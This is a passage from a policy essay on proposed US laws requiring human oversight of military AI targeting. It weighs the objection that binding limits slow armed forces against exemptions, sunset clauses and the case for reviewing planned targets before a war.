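Armed forces object that binding limits would make them slower than an enemy who accepts none. Even sponsors of the rules accept part of this objection. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), warns that failing to match China's and Russia's investment could give those countries a decisive advantage. Small Wars Journal, discussing Gillibrand's bill, reports that engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate beyond what people can handle, and concludes that either the plans or the safeguards will have to be scaled back.

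Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves. His concern is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, since Congress has struggled this year to pass even its annual defence bill.

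Some of the proposals already include exemptions or limits that would end. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), Coons and Reed would require a manual override only until a system reaches a reliability threshold. The House rule on non-AI sources would expire after five years. Several bills exempt defences against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could lead to deaths. Congress could also let a commander exceed a limit on targets per reviewer in an emergency, as long as the commander recorded and reported the reason. Commanders already work this way when they ask for exceptions to their rules of engagement.

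The objection is also weaker for planned attacks than for urgent ones. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure it created by choosing a fast method. A limit on approving fixed targets would mostly slow work that staff can do before a war begins. A force could still attack 5,000 such targets on the first day, but it would have to start checking them earlier or train more people to check them.
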